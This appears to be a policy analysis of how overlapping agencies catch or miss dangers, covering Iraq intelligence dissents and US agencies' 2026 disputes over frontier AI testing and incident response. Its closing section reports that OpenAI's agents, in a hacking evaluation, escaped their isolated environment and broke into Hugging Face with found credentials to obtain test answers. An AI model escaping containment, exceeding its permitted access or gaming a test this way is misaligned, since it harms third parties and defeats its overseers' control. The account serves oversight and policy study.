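Two agencies can both work hard and still miss the same dangers. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of all dangers, and half of those are invisible to both because they use the same test. If their other misses are independent, together they will miss about 11 per cent of dangers, rather than the 4 per cent they would miss if all their misses were independent. A third agency with the same test would lower this only to about 10 per cent, and adding more agencies with that test could not lower it below 10.

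Adding a different method therefore helps more than adding another office that uses the same one. During the West Nile outbreak, New York's state laboratory was useful because it ran a different kind of test from CDC's and could not confirm CDC's diagnosis. A second laboratory running CDC's test would probably have made the same mistake.

American intelligence agencies made the same mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) summarises their joint assessment of October 2002, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making germs. The summary notes no dissent from either claim. The agencies' agreement added very little to the evidence for the laboratories, because the story came mainly from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing it.

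### The dissents over Iraq's aluminium tubes

The agencies did disagree about nuclear weapons, and the dissenters were right. Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This judgement "hinged chiefly" on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy, according to a presidential commission's 2005 report, excerpted by OnTheIssues (2005). The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb.

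Technical experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes poorly suited to that purpose. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed and considered artillery rockets a far more likely use. It pointed to the very large number of tubes Iraq wanted, the way Iraqis had tested them, and how little effort they had made to hide the purchases. The bureau also found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its programme and had probably wanted the tubes for rockets.

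The State Department's bureau wrote that it accepted the judgement of the Energy Department's experts, so the two dissents were really one opinion on the technical question. On the other side, the Army's ground intelligence centre had wrongly concluded that the tubes' material was unusual for rockets. Counting agencies was therefore a poor way to decide who was right, especially since the Energy Department knew much more about centrifuges than most of the agencies that outvoted it.

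The Energy Department also weakened its own case by accepting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it disputed the claim about the tubes. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the main conclusion. An Energy Department analyst later told the presidential commission that the department had not wanted to contradict that conclusion before the war, the Arms Control Association reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quoted a senior intelligence officer as saying that the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but it thought the atmosphere discouraged scepticism.

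Later papers left out the dissents. In December 2002 analysts assessed Iraq's official declaration about its weapons and complained that it failed to explain the tubes. The Senate intelligence committee's chapter *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure* found that two of these assessments had "U.S. analysis" in their titles but omitted both departments' known objections. One of them went to the president before either department could respond.

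But President Bush had already heard about the disagreement in early October, through a one-page summary of the joint assessment, according to the National Journal (2006). The summary reported that both departments thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Mother Jones points out that he still told Congress three months later that Iraq had sought them for nuclear weapons. ISIS (2003), a research institute that had publicised the experts' doubts, attributed the one-sided statements largely to the administration's need to win support for a war. When The New York Times investigated, the Energy Department's partial dissent gave the White House a defence, and a spokesman replied that the agencies, including that department, had largely agreed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

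Overlap helped here up to a point. Two more agencies examined the tubes, found the mistake and put their objections in writing, but nobody had to answer those objections before using the claim. The CIA may have been protecting its standing as the lead analyst, although the president's wish to make a case for war better explains the public statements. Even a united objection from both departments might have changed nothing, since the assessment contained other reasons for concern about Iraq.

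### How information reaches leaders

One episode cannot show whether governments generally do better when their agencies argue. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost compared how leaders organize their diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies. He used data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 to examine which of them started international crises and failed to achieve their aims. By Jost's count, states failed in more than half of the crises they started after the Second World War.

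Jost classifies governments by whether agencies have regular access to the leader and whether they can see and challenge each other's information. Integrated institutions allow both. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others report. Fragmented institutions shut agencies out of the leader's decisions, so their staff have little reason to gather information that nobody will use. Jost also identifies a rare "dictatorial" type but spends little time on it.

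States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises that failed. Jost attributes this to their agencies' ability to check each other before the leader decides. In the 1990s, Pakistani officials could brief the prime minister in a cabinet committee, but they had few ways to share information with each other beforehand. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved a military incursion at Kargil, in Kashmir, expecting a mild diplomatic reaction. Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries would not tolerate it, but the army did not have to check its plan against what they knew.

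The statistical result is harder to interpret than the Kargil story, because leaders choose their institutions. Jost argues that they avoid integrated ones when they fear that well-informed officials could damage them politically. Such leaders may also be more reckless or more isolated for other reasons, in which case some of the effect attributed to institutions would come from personality. Jost finds that nearly two in five leaders switched from one type of institution to another, most of them years after taking office, so personality alone can't determine the choice. But a leader who grows suspicious of officials may start to judge foreign threats badly at the same time.

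Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, finds Jost's argument convincing but thinks it treats information as clearer than it is. Officials, like leaders, can lack important facts, and leaders can reject accurate advice because it conflicts with what they believe. She also notes that it remains unclear which kind of bureaucracy assembles information fastest. This matters for warnings, which often have to work within days. Jost's results concern decisions to start a crisis, and a government that debates effectively before a war could still be slow to recall a contaminated product.

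His distinction is still useful. Many reforms made after failures give agencies better access to senior leaders, for instance through a new committee chaired by a minister. If those agencies still cannot examine each other's evidence, the minister will hear more claims without being better able to judge them.

### Making one agency answer another

Merging agencies can destroy the independence that made a second opinion worth having. Freeman and Rossi favour coordination tools that keep agencies separate. Some only require an agency to consult another. Stronger ones require it to respond publicly to the advice, or forbid it to proceed without the other's consent. Agencies can also sign agreements, which are flexible but usually impossible to enforce in court, or write rules jointly, as the EPA and the fuel-economy regulator did for cars in 2010.

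The National Transportation Safety Board shows what a duty to respond can achieve. The board investigates accidents but cannot regulate. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for rejecting any part of one. The board then publicly grades what recipients do, and by its own count they have acted acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, although the board does the grading itself and may avoid proposing things that nobody would accept.

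A deadline for replying to a recommendation does not require anyone to act on it. After a 1969 crash in Connecticut, the National Transportation Safety Board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Railways resisted the cost for decades. Congress made the systems compulsory only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

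The board can work much faster after a disaster. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 earlier near misses there in data that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already held. In March the board called for a ban on helicopters on part of the route when certain runways were in use, and within days the FAA made a temporary restriction permanent. The board recognised a danger that the FAA had overlooked in its own records, but it usually looks closely only after an accident.

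Referral takes a dispute to somebody above both agencies. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to comment publicly on other agencies' major projects. If the EPA finds a project unsatisfactory for health or the environment, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office. The council can mediate, publish recommendations or pass the dispute to the president, but it cannot veto the project. Federal agencies have made fewer than 30 such referrals, although they have often produced hundreds of environmental impact statements in a year.

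Such a low number of referrals could mean that the procedure is useless, or that it works as a threat. An agency planning a dam might change the design to avoid a public quarrel at the White House, and no referral would be counted. But EPA officials might equally keep quiet because they expect the White House to support the dam. A researcher would have to compare the EPA's early objections with the projects that agencies eventually approved to tell which explanation is right. The procedure also depends on the president's interest in it. In 2025 the council withdrew the regulations on how referrals worked, though the EPA's duty remains in the statute.

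Back-up supervision is potentially the strongest of the three, because the second agency can act by itself. The FDIC can take enforcement action against a bank if the bank's main regulator does not, but it rarely uses this power, and with Washington Mutual it preferred persuasion. The FDIC's lack of access was easier to fix. In 2010 the regulators replaced the agreement that had limited its access to Washington Mutual with one that gave it a continuing presence at the largest banks, without requiring it to show first that a bank was in trouble.

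All these procedures can encourage agencies to favour work that the other body will see. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an overseer who can only veto an agency's new rules and can observe only some of its effort. In their model, oversight can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. A food agency that has to answer every letter from the laboratory might spend more time on its replies and less on testing juice. Having to reply may also make an agency hold more firmly to a rejection, as the experiment with Danish councillors suggested.

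Cooperation is easier when the agency that answers also gains from it. In *Why Cooperation Between Agencies Is (Sometimes) Possible* (2019), Eva Heims studied how national regulators work together through EU bodies. She argued that protecting turf can itself lead regulators to cooperate when they need one another's help to do their own core tasks well. A national drug regulator, for example, may see only three cases of a rare side effect, too few to recognise a pattern without reports from abroad. Sharing reports helps it do its own job better without threatening to replace it. The border guards Busuioc studied behaved in much the same way.

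### Conditions for useful overlap

A government that wanted to keep both the laboratory and the food agency in the juice example could apply these findings by first making sure that the laboratory had its own samples and a different test. If the laboratory only reread the food agency's results, its second opinion would be worth little, and the food agency could stop the review by withholding a file.

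The government would also have to stop each body from relying on the other. It could send both of them some contaminated bottles without identifying them, then record what each body missed separately, because a joint score would not show that one of them had stopped trying.

The laboratory could have the power to hold a shipment for three days, during which the food agency would have to test the bottle and publish its result. The power to order a full recall would produce more false alarms and probably more fights. A short hold does little harm if the laboratory is wrong, and it gives the food agency a reason to respond. If the agency only has a duty to reply, people keep drinking the juice while officials prepare their answer. Whether an alert should trigger temporary protection is also a question for other bodies that can raise an alert but cannot act on it, such as the EU's scientific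 panel on AI.

Somebody also has to decide what to do if the two tests conflict. That person needs to see both results, including the minority view, and needs a deadline. None of this helps much if the person in charge has already chosen an answer. President Bush, for example, had a one-page summary that included the dissent on Iraq's aluminum tubes.

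## Which US agencies are contesting authority over frontier AI?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these models can find software flaws that human experts have overlooked for years, which could help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. No federal law requires companies to submit new models for testing before release, so the US government depends on their consent. During 2026, federal agencies disagreed about which agency should run the tests and who should see the results.

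The main testing body has been a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Early in President Trump's second term, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order changes no statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the new name gave the unit no new powers.

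### What each agency has

| Body | Legal power | Expertise | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | None over developers | Testing frontier models | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Restricts exports of sensitive technology | Export licensing | No regular testing role |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered" under a June 2026 order | Breaking into and defending computer systems | Voluntary, before release |
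| Pentagon | Sets terms in its own contracts | Military uses of AI | As a customer |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI developers | Defending civilian networks | Helps design the voluntary tests |
| National Cyber Director | None over developers | Coordinating cyber policy in the White House | A say in which models are "covered" |
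| Treasury | Powers over parts of the financial system | Risks to banks | Helps design the voluntary tests |
| Energy Department laboratories | None over developers | Nuclear weapons science and supercomputing | Research partnerships |
| White House science office | None; it advises the president | Technology policy | A say in which models are "covered" |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Consumer protection and competition | Can demand documents in an investigation |

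CAISI may discover a danger in a model but cannot take the model off the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security does have power over companies, which Commerce used in 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Having both offices gives Commerce a strong claim on paper to authority over frontier AI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decision to restrict the models, even though its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier.

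CAISI also has a small budget, receiving $10 million a year from Congress according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The Energy Department's laboratories have budgets many times larger, and the NSA's is certainly many times larger too, though it is secret. But CAISI has a group of respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

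The laboratories have a claim because they take part in a large science programme, the Genesis Mission. According to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, the November 2025 mission brings 15 federal agencies together with industry, universities and the laboratories. The mission is meant to use AI for research, not to test whether models are dangerous, but the laboratories' computers and secure buildings would suit either job.

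### From a removed director to a shelved order

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House forced him out four days later. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the unit still had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was also its acting director.

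In May the Commerce Department's CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down until Trump had completed an executive order on AI security. CAISI kept testing models, but the instruction suggests that the White House did not want Commerce to settle the arrangements first.

The order nearly failed. A White House team had spent months negotiating it and consulted executives across the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, then persuaded him in a last-minute call to scrap the May draft, which would have put models through an extended government review. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were caught off guard and unhappy. Bessent feared that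 AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

Trump signed a different version on June 2. The Wall Street Journal described it as a win for Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had both wanted the government to give security more weight when it evaluates models.

### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers the cyber capabilities of AI models. It sets up a secret testing process and creates the category "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. Companies can ask the government whether a model under development belongs in the category. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

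| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | None |
| Design the secret tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) | Consulted |
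| Decide on covered frontier models | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, others from the Pentagon | None |

The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce helps design the tests only through the director of NIST. Treasury also helps design them, but the NSA director does not have to consult either department about covered models. CISA takes part in both the test design and the consultations but leads neither. Treasury also runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, which is surprising because protecting civilian networks is CISA's main job.

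Cairncross has a stronger position than his office's legal powers alone would give him. The order requires the agencies designing the tests to consult the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", which lets him speak for the most powerful official on the president's staff.

One sentence requires the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model becomes "covered", and assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the NSA could then catch its mistakes.

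The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a company can still release a "covered" model. It does not set up tests of whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons, which leaves room for CAISI to continue that work. It also preserves any authority that the law already gives a department, but this did little for CAISI, because no statute sets out its main duties.

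### CAISI after the order

About a week later, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal's sources said some officials saw this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in a section on AI threats but left CAISI out.

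CAISI kept testing models and sharing work with other agencies, so the instruction affected the public more directly than the rest of the government. It was still a serious loss for CAISI. If Carpenter's argument about reputation is right, a small agency without legal powers probably depends heavily on outsiders who know its work and will defend it, and CAISI could no longer show them much of its work.

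OpenAI called for CAISI to get more money and responsibility, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised CAISI's testing and its relationships with leading companies. This praise is weak evidence that CAISI is the best tester, because companies have their own reasons to prefer one tester to another. Analysts thought that security officials might judge models too risky and slow down their release. Before 2008, banks that could choose between regulators tended to prefer the more lenient one.

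The administration finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models at the start of August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than a month later, the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On August 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency had a key role in the new testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

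*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the voluntary reviews were "managed within the Commerce Department" and had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though the order puts three other agencies in charge of the design. Perhaps the secret framework gives Commerce the daily contact with companies while the NSA decides which models are covered. Or perhaps the agencies that won the argument in June found that they needed CAISI's staff to do the work. Transformer mentions reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role. Until the White House publishes the framework, outsiders can't tell which agency has the final word.

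### Commerce and the White House science office

Commerce was also competing with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), led by Michael Kratsios, for influence over AI policy, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). One source dismissed OSTP as a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers.

The two offices jointly ran a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina at the start of September. Kratsios led the first day, when Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke by video. Lutnick led the second and stressed that he had invited people "only in person". One source claimed that Musk would have attended in person if the offices had coordinated better, while another said that he had always planned to appear by video. The quarrel is trivial, but somebody took it to a reporter, which suggests that relations were bad.

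The White House denied that there was a conflict. A spokesperson told Curi that the story was "fake news" and that the president's team was working closely together, and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team". In June another spokeswoman had called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross. The White House would presumably deny a conflict even if there were one. However, most of the evidence of a conflict comes from unnamed officials, who may be taking part in the disputes they describe and therefore not neutral.

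The agencies' joint work is better evidence of cooperation. In August NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science to work on AI together (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On October 16 CAISI, the NSA and CISA published joint advice for companies whose AI systems act outside their instructions during training or testing (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). But the document leaves the boundary between CAISI and the NSA unsettled on incident reports, since it asks companies to report such incidents voluntarily to both (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

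### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Its promises include internal controls on models and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On October 4, Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

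The Force's reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. This list, from Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, does not include Lutnick or anyone else from Commerce. The White House has released few details, so Commerce may be missing because the list is incomplete rather than because it was deliberately excluded.

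The choice of chair matters for the NSA because Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But he does not seem to have full control of the Force. Curi describes "competing fiefdoms" among its members. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight from behind the scenes, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow companies down. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win the AI race. He also suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Those agencies could then dispute the limits of their authority, unless the Force also recommended who should settle disagreements between them.

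At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science and technology council to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying the group had also set out a path for ensuring companies carried out the accord. The Force's own report is due 120 days after it began, which would be early February 2027 if the count runs from Trump's announcement. Sacks, one of the leading sceptics of regulation, sits on what appears to be the same science council, so he may help write the study of risks.

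The science office has no regulatory powers, but it also gained some influence from Trump's order on terminology, which gave his science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can adopt the definition, but that a broader or narrower one could change which products existing laws cover.

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It cited two former officials who knew about the discussions. Some critics fear that CAISI might soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and pointed to the Force instead.

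Because the reporting line is informal, CAISI staff who found something alarming might not know whether to tell the head of NIST or their White House contact first, and each could assume that the other would pass it on. By comparison, little changed at the Pentagon's main AI office that autumn. It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13 but said that its existing programmes would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

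### Should spies or civilians run the tests?

One argument for having security agencies test AI models is that judging whether a model is good at hacking requires knowing what skilled hackers can already do, much of which is secret. Publishing a test could also reveal to foreign governments which weaknesses the Americans were looking for. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the realistic purpose of testing is to give the government a head start on attacks and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway.

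That is a decent argument for keeping some results secret, but it holds only if the tests serve a single purpose. A government that mainly wants a head start may have little interest in telling the public that a model is dangerous. The NSA also has conflicting duties, because it protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If a model reveals a flaw in widely used software, the NSA may be tempted to keep the flaw secret for its own use, while a civilian body would have less reason to.

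Civilian testers can show their work to outside researchers, who may find errors. They can also examine dangers unrelated to espionage. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Companies may also be more candid with a body that is neither a spy agency nor a regulator, though this is harder to verify.

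The Federation of American Scientists proposes leaving the final decision with the security agencies but having existing government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but several work closely with the agencies they would be checking, so they would guard better against industry pressure than against mistaken assumptions they share with the NSA.

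Britain has combined the two approaches. Its AI Security Institute is the government's main office for overseeing frontier AI and, according to Transformer, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers. However, it works with the national cyber security agency, a former official of Britain's electronic spying agency became its interim director, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. In documents on recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since companies choose what to publish and some of its findings may be secret. Britain's example suggests that a testing body can be part of a civilian department and still work with the intelligence agencies.

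### Where Congress might put the work

Congress could settle part of the dispute by giving one body the job in law. The proposals differ on which department should have it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in late June, would put CAISI's present duties into statute and keep it at Commerce. The bill would allow CAISI up to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule permits, and order a study of whether it should move from NIST to another part of the department. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft's section on overriding state AI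 laws alienated most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would move further from the present arrangement by creating a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department.

Two people told Transformer that some House members have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. One reason is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with telling a leading American company that its product is unsafe. The Agriculture Department may have faced a similar conflict over bird flu in dairy cattle. But War is a major buyer of AI, and the Energy laboratories have partnerships with AI companies, so moving CAISI to either would partly replace one conflict with another.

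These talks took place in the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST and much of the Energy Department's research but not the War or State Departments. Its members would have had no reason to consider War or State if they cared only about keeping authority for agencies they oversee, as Freeman and Rossi's less charitable explanation would suggest.

### How much of this is turf?

Some positions are easy to predict from people's jobs. Bessent worried about banks, and Treasury received a role in testing and a clearinghouse to run. The NSA wants access to every model, and breaking into computers is close to what Halperin would have called the agency's essence. Officials are unlikely to defend their turf more directly than in the complaint, made through a reporter, that a new group had received CAISI's existing work.

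Other positions are harder to explain this way. Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is wary of new rules, while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, wants a larger role in testing. The two positions are compatible if the NSA wants models mainly for its own work, but the Pentagon does not have a single interest. Sacks's position is even harder to explain, because he had no department to enlarge. He has argued that a "thicket of laws" already applies to AI, and he opposes a new regulator anywhere in government. His call to Trump in May overturned months of bargaining between officials who represented departments, which supports Krasner's point that access to the president can matter more than any agency's interests.

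Burns's removal also looks more like a result of the dispute with Anthropic than an attack on CAISI's authority. His replacement stayed for months, which would be surprising if the aim had been to weaken the unit, since any competent director would have been an obstacle. But the dispute does not explain the deleted announcement in May, because Anthropic was not among the three companies in it. In that case, the timing suggests the White House wanted to decide the division of work itself.

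The halt to CAISI's reports is the strongest candidate for a case of rivalry. Officials linked it to carrying out the June order, which suggested a temporary pause, but the administration finished its framework in August and CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Secrecy about hacking could justify withholding some results permanently, but not results about other dangers. Unnamed officials linked the halt to Cairncross's wish for more control, and the White House has not given a detailed reason that would rule this out.

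So far, though, nobody has shown that these disputes kept a specific warning from an agency that needed it. CAISI was still sharing its work inside the government when it stopped publishing. Outside researchers lost access, and researchers like them proved regulators wrong in the Flint water crisis.

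## Which US agency would respond to a frontier AI incident or a dangerous capability finding?

If an AI agent hacks a company or someone steals a copy of a model, the FBI would normally lead the investigation. But no federal law or published directive names a lead agency for a dangerous capability finding, which is a test result showing that a model could cause large-scale harm or seriously help someone else cause it. The same is true when a developer loses control of a model inside its own systems. In both cases the developer would probably know first, and federal law does not require it to tell anyone.

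Two events in the summer of 2026 tested what the government would do. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and data.

### Powers written for other threats

Officials facing an AI emergency could use several powers, but most are older than frontier AI.

| Power | What it lets officials do | Written with AI in mind? |
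|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive on cyber incidents (2016) | Divide the response among the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies | No |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require a licence before a company gives technology to foreigners | No, though it covers emerging technologies in general |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put government orders first and demand information from companies | No |
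| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block transactions in an emergency that comes largely from abroad | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Investigate unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court to stop them | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Test models that companies volunteer | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Receive incident reports and seek fines | Yes |
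| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Receive incident reports and seek fines | Yes |

None of the three measures written for AI lets anyone order a company to stop running a model, so an official who wants to do so must adapt a law written for something else. The emergency-powers act is a poor fit when the danger comes from an American company's own model, and the Defense Production Act is better at making companies produce things than at making them stop. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

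The FTC could argue that a developer deceived its customers by breaking its published safety promises. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the bodies investigating alleged AI harms more aggressively. But consumer-protection cases usually take months, unless a judge grants a temporary order.

### An AI agent breaks into another company

Under the 2016 directive, the FBI investigates who carried out a cyberattack, while CISA helps victims repair their systems and warns other possible targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence brings together what the intelligence agencies know. The victim usually notices the attack first and calls the FBI or CISA.

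That is roughly how the Hugging Face case began. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13, they used credentials they had found online to get into its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

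The government heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it, and said in its July 16 disclosure that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to evidence that their own agents were involved, and on July 20 the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. By then Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to sources in Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

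What the government did next is much less clear. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities", but Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* does not identify them. OpenAI's public account (2026) names a security company and two research groups that were helping, but no US agency. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. On July 31 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The FBI and CISA may have done a good deal in private that the public record does not show.

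The directive is also written for attacks in which the FBI has to identify and catch the attacker. OpenAI identified itself, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed the company had meant no harm. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break in intentionally, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done. The urgent question was whether OpenAI should keep running such tests, and neither the FBI nor CISA has the authority to decide that. OpenAI began shutting the test down on July 20 and stopped all work with the main model involved on July 25, both voluntarily.

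### What the states would have heard

OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to California either. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official at the emergency office said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

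The law sets a high threshold. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. KQED reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is slightly narrower than that. It applies to models that deceive their developers during a test designed to provoke deception, and a test that killed someone would presumably still count. OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody, so the official was probably right.

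New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but a shorter deadline does not help if the incident falls below the reporting threshold. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien think the intrusion probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois.

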